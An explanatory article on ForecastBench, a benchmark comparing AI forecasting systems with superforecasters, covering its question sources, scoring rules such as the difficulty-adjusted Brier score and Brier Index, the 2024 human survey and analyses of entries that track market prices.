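# ForecastBench: a benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters on future events

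## What ForecastBench asks, and what its questions leave out

ForecastBench is a benchmark that measures how accurately AI systems predict future events. Every two weeks, its operators release a set of yes/no questions, AI systems answer each one with a probability, and a program scores the answers as the outcomes become known. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) built the benchmark with researchers at New York University and the University of California, Berkeley, and first published it in September 2024. A grant from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, funds the benchmark until at least mid-2027.

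The rankings include AI systems and two human groups: the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term "superforecaster" comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-authored the benchmark.

The basic measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the difference also rewards forecasters for giving the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21,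 while someone who says 90% to look decisive can expect 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

### Why the questions have to be about the future

Earlier tests of AI forecasting mostly used questions with known answers. Such questions can still test a language model if they concern events after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, because that text should not contain the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate in 2023. The question resolved on 1 January 2024, and it is a fair test for any model whose training data stops before the end of 2023.

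A test made of questions that have already resolved can't measure forecasting in a later model whose training data includes the answers. ForecastBench co-author Danny Halawi had earlier worked on a test whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and by September 2024 the newest models had training data that extended past all of those dates. Training cutoffs are also less certain than they appear, because researchers usually estimate them from the dates of the text used in the first and largest stage of training, and later stages can add newer facts. Developers also gain financially from high scores, and Karger and colleagues cite several studies that found benchmark questions, or memorised answers to them, in popular models.

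Questions about next month avoid leaked answers because nobody knows the answers yet. But researchers have to wait to score the forecasts, and they can't repeat the same test on later models, since the answers of a model released in 2026 to questions from July 2024 couldn't be treated as forecasts.

### One round, step by step

Every day at midnight UTC, an automated system collects new questions, current prices and results from nine sources and adds them to a question bank. Four of the sources are prediction markets or forecasting platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of events. FRI calls questions from these sources "market questions" and prefers those with a lot of active trading, which tend to be better written. The other five sources are regularly updated data series, which the system uses to generate "dataset questions" by filling in a template. The bank held 6,435 questions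 when Karger and colleagues described it in 2024.

| Source | What it supplies | Questions in the 2024 bank |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Market questions | 915 |
| Metaculus | Market questions | 722 |
| Manifold | Market questions | 405 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Market questions | 18 |
| ACLED | Counts of protests, riots and armed conflict | 3,220 |
| Yahoo! Finance | Share prices | 509 |
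| Wikipedia | Records and rankings, such as chess ratings | 428 |
| FRED | US economic data | 166 |
| DBnomics | Data series from many statistical providers | 52 |

In the round of 28 September 2025, one market question, taken from Manifold, was "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" One dataset question, built from Wikipedia, was whether the Canadian swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later.

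Ten days before forecasts are due, the system draws a question set from the bank. It is designed to take equal numbers from each source and spread them evenly over topics within each source. This keeps ACLED, which supplies half the bank, from filling half the test. An exactly equal split was impossible with the 2024 counts, because each of the four market sources would have had to supply about 62 of the 250 market questions, and the RAND platform had only 18. An AI model, GPT-4o mini in the original version, sorts the questions by topic and removes poor ones.

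On the same day, the system records a freeze value for every question. This is the market price for a market question and the latest value of the series for a dataset question, such as a chess player's current rating. Each question includes its freeze value, which is usually ten days old by the deadline.

The ten-day gap leaves time to survey human forecasters in the rounds that include them. Outside AI teams get one day. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, the questions go online at 00:00 UTC on the due date and the answers must arrive by 23:59:59 the same day. The short window and the large number of questions are meant to make it impractical for a team to have people write the answers by hand.

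Some systems do not answer every question. FRI originally filled in a missing dataset forecast with 50% and a missing market forecast with the crowd's price on the due date. Karger and colleagues conceded that the market rule might look too generous, but they did not want teams to gain an advantage just by scraping the market websites. *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's published code and data (Dominus, 2026), reports that a system must now answer at least 95% of the questions to appear in the rankings, and that FRI fills in any missing forecasts with 50%.

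A market question takes one forecast and resolves when its source platform declares an answer. A dataset question can take up to eight forecasts, each for a different date: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days after the deadline, then one, three, five and ten years after it. When each date arrives, the system looks up the series and scores that forecast. If the publisher later revises the data, the score changes too.

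Many market questions stay open for months or years, and the original design gave them provisional scores. Until a question resolved, a forecast's score was its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast on the platform. Karger and colleagues defended this by arguing that crowd forecasts drift towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. That is reasonable on average, but it favours agreement with the crowd, so a forecaster who sees something the crowd has missed scores badly until the question resolves. If the crowd forecast is 40%, a forecaster who said 40% has a provisional score of 0, and one who said 90% has 0.25. If the event then happens, the scores become 0.36 and 0.01.

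### From 1,000 questions to 500

In 2024 each set had 1,000 questions, and half of them were combination questions. A combination question pairs two ordinary ones and asks for the probability of each joint outcome: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. These questions were meant to test whether a model understands how events are related. In one example from Karger and colleagues, a record high for the S&P 500 share index is almost unrelated to Spain winning the World Cup, so multiplying the two probabilities is good enough. In their other example, a record high and a US recession are strongly linked, so multiplying would give the wrong answer.

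A combination question that paired two dataset questions needed four probabilities at each of eight dates, or 32 in all. With the set split evenly between market and dataset questions, a full entry came to about 11,250 probabilities, 9,000 of them for combination questions. FRI didn't give combination questions to humans, because superforecasters' time is expensive and it wanted them to concentrate on the ordinary questions.

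The team's slides for a 2025 machine-learning conference, *ForecastBench* (2025), still show the 1,000-question format. By October 2025, when FRI relaunched the benchmark and opened it to outside entrants, it no longer included combination questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's announcement, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describes a round of 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions but gives no reason for the smaller set. Dominus found the same format in use in August 2026. The change made the human and AI tests more alike, since both now consist only of ordinary questions. It also removed a type of question on which language models had done significantly worse, according to Karger and colleagues.

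### Three leaderboards

The relaunch also split the rankings into two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard covers models as their developers release them, with no search, extra software or market prices. FRI uses it to track the progress of the models themselves. The tournament leaderboard is open to anyone and allows any method, including web search, special training and several models voting together. Entrants also receive the market's freeze value. On both leaderboards, models receive the current value of the data series for dataset questions. Dominus reports that FRI plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

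A new system appears on the leaderboard only after 50 days, because FRI's analysis showed that rankings need about that long to become reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October. A preliminary leaderboard lists a system once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days, but it leaves out market questions.

Sources disagree about how far to trust the preliminary board. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in July 2026, calls the board's early results robust, based on a stability analysis. Good Judgment, a company that sells its own superforecasters' forecasts, had reason to disagree. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind systems were above the superforecaster median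 on that board in March 2026, but three had fallen below it by mid-April as more questions resolved. Both can be right, because a ranking can be stable overall while systems near the median keep crossing it. But people use the board to learn whether a system is above or below the superforecasters, and those crossings change the answer.

### What kind of forecasting is this?

The main tournament ranking gives market and dataset questions equal weight, but FRI thinks market questions are a better test of human-like skill because they more often require judgment about new, one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up a series and calculating how often it has moved by a given amount, a tedious task that language models do quickly.

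Good Judgment disputes how clearly market questions differ from dataset questions. It has a commercial interest in the answer, since its customers pay for human forecasts, but its examples are easy to check. It wrote in April 2026 that some market questions are really dataset questions "in market clothing", such as the number of casualties in an ongoing war or the price of a commodity on a given day. In July it added two examples that FRI itself had cited as market questions: whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that both can be resolved with sports databases and climate records.

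The objection confuses how a question resolves with how a person would forecast it. Almost any well-written question can be resolved by looking something up. The September 2025 round included a question on whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of that month. It resolves by a casualty count, but a forecaster would have to judge whether the two governments would fight. The warmest-July question supports Good Judgment's case better, since a forecaster can rely mostly on temperature records and climate models. Good Judgment gives only examples and doesn't estimate how many of the 250 market questions in a round are of this kind.

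Perhaps more important, Dominus reports that about half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means the crowd considers them nearly settled. If a market's 97% is accurate, even perfect foresight would improve on it by only about 0.03 Brier points on average, compared with 0.25 on a question at even odds. So a large part of the benchmark's "judgment" half does little to test judgment, whatever the questions are about.

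Good Judgment's broader complaint is that few of the questions resemble what decision-makers ask about, such as emerging risks or political situations with little data. It gathers its own topics from decision-makers and would like a benchmark to do the same. The problem is partly one of supply, since FRI takes what the platforms offer, which is what their users like to bet on. Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, estimates in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) that the major prediction markets carry only about 1,000 interesting global issues, excluding sports, cryptocurrency and bets on what a public figure will say. A benchmark that used only those issues, at 250 a round and without repeats, would run out in eight weeks.

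Dataset questions have no such shortage, but their templates are public and rarely change. Good Judgment calls them a blind test for the superforecasters of 2024 and an open-book test for the AI teams of 2026. Nobody can memorise answers to questions about the future, but a team can study how often riots in the Philippines exceed their yearly average, or how often a swimming record lasts another month, and tune a system to those patterns. Asking only about the future therefore does much less to prevent overfitting than to prevent leaked answers, and Karger and colleagues criticised fixed benchmarks for both problems.

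Forecast horizons extend to ten years, but the first forecasts date from 21 July 2024, so even their three-year horizon falls in July 2027, about when the original funding commitment ends. All results so far on dataset questions therefore come from horizons of a year or less. When a system has just completed its 50-day wait, only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts from its first round have come due. Each system also answers each question only once, on one day. Good Judgment's forecasters revise their estimates as news arrives, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well anyone does this.

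The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) lists the yes/no format among the benchmark's limitations. The format excludes questions such as which of five parties will win an election or how fast an economy will grow. A finance ministry would usually rather have a range for growth than the probability that growth will exceed 2%. In July 2026, FRI announced that in the autumn it would collect new superforecaster forecasts, update the dataset questions and add quantile questions. Forecasters answer a quantile question with a value instead of a probability, such as the growth rate that the economy has a 95% chance of staying below. FRI does not appear to have introduced the updated dataset questions or the quantile questions by early December 2026.

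The combination questions used to test links between events, which researchers now study separately. Dividing the chance of a recession together with a record high by the chance of a record high gives the chance of a recession *if* there is a record high. Policymakers need these conditional forecasts when choosing between options. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November, after talking with people at FRI, that the institute had tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that top superforecasters were still ahead on conditional questions, and expected results from a new experiment within a few months.

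## The human forecasters and the 2024 result

Every superforecaster score on ForecastBench is based on one survey in July 2024. FRI drew 200 questions from that round's set of 1,000, half market questions and half dataset questions. It asked two groups of people these questions in the days before the 21 July deadline, and the AI models answered the same 200 as part of their longer test.

### The two surveys

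FRI recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first took a short survey with a few forecasting and comprehension tasks, which FRI used to exclude people who answered suspiciously fast or sent many entries from one internet address. FRI paid each person $10 for the main survey, which took an hour. Each person answered 20 of the 200 questions, chosen at random, and explained their reasoning.

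A typical member of the public had an hour to give about 90 probabilities, or only about 40 seconds for each, because each dataset question required forecasts for eight dates. The group was not representative of any country. Three-quarters were under 35, and 31% lived in South Africa. Each question received at least 40 forecasts from the public, and 49 on average.

The 39 superforecasters had nine days to make their forecasts. Each was guaranteed $1,000, plus bonuses for individual accuracy. They began alone, each with 20 random questions. About halfway through, FRI moved them into a group stage, where they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions and change their answers. Many also answered questions outside their own 20. Questions received eight superforecaster forecasts on average, or about 41 per person, but some questions received only three.

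Good Judgment describes these superforecasters as working "largely alone, with minimal updating", and cites randomised trials in which forecasting teams beat individuals. That description fits the first half of the nine-day forecasting period better than the second. It is a fair description of the period after the deadline, when nobody could revise a forecast.

Both groups saw the freeze values. For example, a question on whether a politician would blame an election defeat on a deepfake came with the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 29%. The models that received market prices are therefore the most comparable to the humans.

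FRI scored the median forecast of each group, because one careless answer can't move a median far. Suppose three people give an event 10%, 15% and 90%, and it doesn't happen. The median forecast of 15% scores 0.02, while the three individual scores average 0.28. A group's median is usually more accurate than its average member, though Karger and colleagues treated the median as representative of the group.

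### Seven ways to run a model

Karger and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. They used seven set-ups but did not test every model in all seven.

| Set-up | Reasoning instructions | News | Market prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | No | No |
| Scratchpad | Yes | No | No |
| Scratchpad with news | Yes | Yes | No |
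| Zero-shot with freeze values | No | No | Yes |
| Scratchpad with freeze values | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scratchpad with news and freeze values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ensemble | Yes | Yes | No |

In the zero-shot set-up, the model gives a probability straight away. In the scratchpad set-up, it is instructed to restate the question, list and rate reasons for "no" and then for "yes", give an initial probability, check it for over- or underconfidence, and finally give its answer. For the runs with news, one language model wrote search queries for a news service, and another summarised the relevant articles.

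The ensemble combined nine forecasts for each question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered three prompts written by superforecasters. One prompt told the model to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and adjust it for the details of the case. The team combined the nine forecasts in three ways, using the median and two versions of the geometric mean.

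### Superforecasters first, the public and Claude level

The superforecaster median beat the public and every model on the 200 shared questions. The Brier scores below cover forecasts up to 180 days ahead.

| Forecaster | Dataset | Market | Overall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.076–0.116 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.101–0.141 |
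| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scratchpad with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.099–0.146 |
| The same, with news added | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.127 | 0.104–0.150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scratchpad only | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.113–0.158 |

The figures changed slightly as more questions resolved. In the launch announcement, Karger, Bastani and colleagues gave 0.093 for superforecasters, 0.107 for the public and 0.111 for the best model.

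The superforecasters' lead over both the public and Claude was statistically significant (p < 0.001), even though the intervals in the table overlap. Each interval mostly reflects variation in question difficulty, which affects all forecasters. The significance test removes that shared variation by comparing two forecasters question by question. It would therefore detect even a tiny advantage that was the same on every question, however wide the intervals were.

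The test assumes that the questions are independent, but some clearly aren't. A fall in the stock market would decide many share-price questions at once. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it changes their conclusion, because the questions come from so many fields. Their breakdown by topic gives some reason for caution. Economics and business supplied 181 of the 498 scored forecasts. Claude scored 0.224 on them, not much better than always forecasting 50%, while the superforecasters scored 0.134. If every forecast counts equally, this category accounts for about four-fifths of Claude's total deficit. The superforecasters were also ahead in six of the other seven categories, though mostly by small margins. Claude was slightly ahead on environment and energy.

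Claude and the public were level overall, but Claude was better on dataset questions and the public was better on market questions.

When models were not given market prices, the best was again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.136. Its score on dataset questions was the same with or without the prices, so the whole difference came from market questions, where its score worsened from 0.107 to 0.133 without them. Even the superforecasters, who scored 0.074 on the market questions, did not beat the 0.073 that a forecaster would have scored by submitting the crowd's price on the due date.

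News articles made Claude's scores slightly worse on the shared questions, with or without market prices, and clearly worse on the full set of 1,000, where its score went from 0.123 to 0.143. But this result comes from one retrieval system, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, already a weak model by then, wrote the summaries, so it is poor evidence that current information is useless to a forecaster.

### A calculated human score on combination questions

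The gap widened when Karger and colleagues added combination questions. On ordinary and combination questions together, superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130.

The human forecasters had answered only questions about single events. For pairs in which people had forecast both events, the researchers multiplied the two probabilities as if the events were independent. If someone gave 60% to one event and 50% to the other, the researchers assigned them a forecast of 30% for both happening.

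Independence is a poor assumption for many of the pairs. One combination question asked whether it would be warmer at two French weather stations on a later date. Suppose each station has a 50% chance of being warmer, but they share the same weather, so there is a 40% chance that both are warmer, a 40% chance that neither is, and a 10% chance of each mixed result. A forecaster who knew this could expect a score of 0.165, averaged over the four outcomes. A forecaster who multiplied the two 50% chances would give each outcome 25% and could expect a score of 0.1875.

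Karger and colleagues therefore say the human figure underestimates how well superforecasters would do. That is right if superforecasters would have judged the links between events well. But multiplying their forecasts for the separate events also ensured that the four probabilities added up to 100%, and people answering from scratch could easily give probabilities that don't. The 0.076 is best read as a calculation from human forecasts, because nobody measured how well people do this task.

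The models' weakness on combination questions is easier to establish. These questions tend to produce lower (better) Brier scores because only one of the four possible outcomes can happen, so even a forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.1875 instead of 0.25. Adding them should have improved everyone's average. Both human groups improved, but Claude's score worsened from 0.122 to 0.131.

### A crowd against a single model

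Bastani and colleagues announced FRI's relaunch of the benchmark on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025. A commenter called aog objected there that the main comparison set one model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member. The commenter argued that it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. FRI had not replied in that thread by July 2026.

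Crowds do typically beat individuals, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that this is true of language models as well as people. Whether the comparison is unfair depends on its purpose. An organisation deciding whether to replace a panel of superforecasters with a model needs to compare the model with the panel. Someone asking whether a model forecasts as well as an expert needs individual scores, which the headline figures don't include. The objection applies even more to the public median, which drew on about 49 people per question. Claude matched that median, so in 2024 it was probably already more accurate than a typical participant.

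The ensemble should have provided the crowd of models that aog asked for, but its best version scored 0.155 on the full 1,000 questions, worse than the 0.143 that GPT-4 Turbo scored alone without market prices. Oddly, the ensemble scored 0.242 on dataset questions, barely better than always answering 50%, yet its 0.068 on market questions beat every individual model that lacked market prices. Many missing answers would produce this pattern, because FRI filled gaps with 50% on dataset questions and the crowd's price on market questions. Karger and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and until someone rules it out, the ensemble's scores are weak evidence about crowds of models.

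A smaller trial on older questions is easier to interpret. Combining the three models gave scores between 0.194 and 0.197. That was better than GPT-4o (0.207) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.214) but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone (0.178), although the differences are within the margin of error. Combining forecasts may help little when there are only three models and one is apparently much stronger than the others.

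In the same quarter as FRI's survey, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a group of human forecasters with a group of bots. In its *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the median forecast of ten professionals was significantly better than that of nine top bots on 113 questions (p = 0.036). So the superforecasters' lead in 2024 was probably not just due to comparing a group with a single model.

More recent results from Metaculus also count against the idea that human forecasters depend on the crowd effect. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a near tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the top ten bots. Ranked individually, four of the professionals finished above every bot. If the humans were competitive only because their forecasts were pooled, the bots should have ranked higher individually. The objection also has less force on ForecastBench now, because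 the leading system in July 2026, built by Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

### Two projections of when models would catch up

Karger and colleagues also estimated how much models would have to improve to match the superforecasters. They first plotted each model's Brier score against its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer, without knowing which model wrote which. Models with higher ratings tended to forecast better (r = −0.68). Extending this trend, they estimated that models would match the superforecasters at a rating of about 1406, with a 95% interval of 1346 to 1633. The equation printed with the graph gives a rating of about 1376 for the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.096, which is well inside that interval.

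Their second projection used training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, and put parity at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The interval runs from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁸, an almost 900-fold range. The underlying correlation was only just significant (p = 0.046), and some of the compute figures were estimates by the research group Epoch AI or by Karger and colleagues.

Neither mark is easy to check against later models. An Arena rating depends on which other models are on the site and what its voters prefer, so a rating of 1406 may not mean the same thing two years later. Bastani and colleagues didn't report whether any model had passed either mark by October 2025, and based their projection on how forecasting scores had changed over time. The best model on their leaderboard was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081,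 on a revised scale that adjusts for question difficulty.

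## How scores are compared, and what the market price contributes

GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. When two forecasters answer different questions, their raw Brier scores depend on how predictable the questions were as well as on the forecasters' skill.

The predictability of the questions can easily affect a score more than the forecaster's skill does. Suppose a forecaster knows only how often a type of event happens and always gives that frequency, *b*, as the forecast. The expected Brier score is then *b*(1 − *b*), as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains. That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster scores about five times better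 on the rarer events without knowing any more about which ones will happen.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared 12 forecasting set-ups on 400 ForecastBench questions. Differences between questions explained 62.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between set-ups explained 2.7%. Among the seven language models in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), questions explained 85.2% of the variation and models explained 0.5%.

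### Subtracting each question's difficulty

FRI's solution, introduced in October 2025, is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. It subtracts each question's estimated difficulty from the forecaster's squared error and averages the results. It then adds the average difficulty of all questions, which returns the score to roughly the usual scale:

adjusted score = average of (squared error − question difficulty) + average difficulty of all questions

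On the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the market gave 80% to an event that didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% has a squared error of 0.49, and subtracting the difficulty gives −0.15. Dominus reports that FRI chose this rule so that forecasters could rank above the market only by outperforming it.

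Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own results with a two-way fixed effects model:

bᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here bᵢⱼ is the squared error of forecaster *i* on question *j*. The model splits it into a part that belongs to the forecaster (αᵢ), a part that belongs to the question (γⱼ) and a remainder (εᵢⱼ). The fitted values of αᵢ and γⱼ are those that minimize the sum of the squared remainders. One way to find them, which Murphy uses in his own analysis, is to estimate each question's difficulty from how much worse than usual its forecasters did, re-estimate each forecaster's level with those difficulties removed, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

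An invented example shows how this can link forecasters who never answered the same question.

| | Average on easy questions | Average on hard questions | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | did not answer | 0.08 |
| Older model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Newer model | did not answer | 0.17 | 0.17 |

By raw score, the newer model is about half as accurate as the superforecasters. But the older model answered both sets of questions and scored 0.10 worse on the hard set. If the hard questions worsen everyone's score by that much, the newer model would have scored 0.07 on the easy set, slightly better than the superforecasters.

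FRI tested the method in simulation by comparing its rankings with a known true ranking. According to Dominus, the rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.64 for the raw Brier score. Metaculus's Peer Score, which compares forecasters with others who answered the same question, reached 0.81. The adjustment clearly improves on the raw score. But the correlation across all forecasters can be high even when some who are ranked next to each other are in the wrong order, and whether AI has caught up depends on the order of a few at the top.

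### The chain back to 2024

Many models serve as the older model in the example. Some answered the July 2024 questions and then answered later ones alongside newer models, which in turn shared questions with even newer models. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". The Forecasting Research Institute warned in July 2026 that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

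Random errors in the chain partly cancel out, because many models serve as links at once. A bigger problem is the assumption that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. In the example, the superforecasters are assumed to score 0.18 on the hard questions. If they would really have scored 0.15, because people cope better than AI systems do with whatever made those questions hard, they would have beaten the newer model's 0.17 and the adjustment would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The benchmark's data can't rule this out, because humans have answered only one round and the difficulty of every later dataset question is measured only on AI systems.

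Ageing models could also distort the chain. A language model without search knows less about the present each month after its training data ends. As its scores worsen, new questions look harder than they are, and the newer systems that answer them get too much credit. Dominus reports that FRI stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. This reduces the distortion but lengthens the chain, because no model that answered alongside the humans in July 2024 can help estimate the difficulty of questions from after July 2025.

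Market questions on the tournament leaderboard don't need the chain, since every round has its own market prices. Comparing scores on them instead requires assuming that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on all kinds of questions. Dominus found that the average entry does best against the market when the price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0% or 100%, a difference of about 0.035 Brier points. Forecasters who happened to get more questions priced near 50% would therefore look better than they are. But the difference is only 0.013 for strong entries, and correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters answered improves their score by just 0.0006.

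### The Brier Index

In March 2026, FRI replaced the Brier score with the Brier Index as the leaderboard's main measure. The reason, according to Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, was that Brier scores are in squared units, so it is hard to tell whether 0.086 is good or whether a gap of 0.017 is large. The index takes the square root and reverses the scale:

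Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. A Brier score of 0.09 converts to an index of 70%, which is what someone would get by giving 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that didn't. The index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side every time but have an index of only 51%.

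The announcement originally said that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts. Readers pointed out that this was wrong, and FRI published a correction on 5 March. With a single question, the index depends on the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58% by forecasting 70%, but 70% by forecasting 100%.

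The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated that with ten independent questions, the best forecast to submit is already very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds. The error didn't affect the rankings, because FRI averages the Brier scores first and converts only the average. Converting each question's score before averaging would have favoured overconfident systems.

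The order of these steps also affects the overall score. On the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, the superforecasters had an index of 63.9% on dataset questions and 80.3% on market questions. Their overall index was 70.9%, because FRI averages the two Brier scores before converting the result to an index. Averaging the two indices would have given 72.1%. At those levels, an extra point on dataset questions raises the overall index almost twice as much as an extra point on market questions.

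### A lower score for the same forecasts

By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' raw Brier score on these was 0.0830, while the market price on the due date scored 0.1003. Lower scores are better, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173.

This result looks better for the superforecasters than the 2024 results, in which they did no better than the crowd on market questions. The 2024 results included provisional scores, which favoured forecasts that agreed with the crowd, whereas all 57 of these questions have real outcomes.

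FRI converts −0.0173 into an index by first adding the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 in August. The sum is 0.0596, and its square root is 0.244. Subtracting that from 1 gives an index of 75.6%. In April the same forecasts had an index of 80.3%.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' squared error minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
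| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3% | 75.6% |

The entire 4.7-point fall came from the second row. As more questions resolved, the market's average squared error rose by 37%, and FRI adds that average to everyone's score. This doesn't affect the order of the forecasters on any one day, but it changes the distances between their scores. In April, Good Judgment used the published figures of 80.3 and 75.8 to say, correctly at the time, that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, the same performances would have made the AI system's error only about a third larger.

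### When a forecast matches the price

FRI uses the market price to measure how difficult a market question is, and it gives entrants on the tournament leaderboard a slightly older price for the same question. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the top model on market questions, although developers had released several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly repeating the prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly that price. Half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price.

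The difficulty adjustment does not discourage systems from copying the market price. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, points out that when all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's error lowers every score by the same amount. The ranking does not change, so a system that copies an accurate price keeps its high place.

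Good Judgment wrote in April that it would be surprised if other entrants had not found the same shortcut, and complained in July that nobody had investigated whether the top systems were doing more than aggregating prices. Dominus examined 531 sets of forecasts and found that 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices, and nine of those were above 0.99. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts.

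Resemblance alone doesn't prove copying, though. Two accurate forecasters will agree most of the time, especially when about half the questions have prices close to 0% or 100%. Dominus also compared forecasts with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the question set. A match could mean that a system adjusted the older price, looked up the newer one, or reached the same number independently. Outside teams don't publish their prompts. The evidence that GPT-4.5 copied the price is stronger because FRI ran the model itself, knew that the price was in the prompt, and gave the model no way to search for news.

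The superforecasters also had the market prices and used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. This is sensible because a price summarises what many other people think. Forbidding forecasters to look at prices would test a more artificial skill. The important question for the comparison is whether a forecaster improves on the price.

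### What a pure copier would score

Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, calculated the index of an imaginary entrant that submits the price from the question set unchanged. On 3,175 resolved questions, the question-set price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the due date. The entrant would score about 0.0076 worse than the market price FRI uses as its reference, which gives an index of 70.93%.

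| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5% |
| FRI's own model runs, with the price (median) | 68.1% |
| Copying the price in the question set | 70.9% |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3% |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6% |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6% |

The first two rows come from the same models answering the same questions, so they show the effect of the price directly. The price raised the models' scores by about 16 points and improved 29 of 30 runs. The models still scored below the copier, so on average their changes to the price made it worse. Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than the copier.

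Dominus then tested whether any entry had beaten the market by more than luck would explain. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus repeatedly redrew the questions at random to see how much the entry's average varied. With so many tests, a few entries will seem to beat the market by chance, so Dominus used a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

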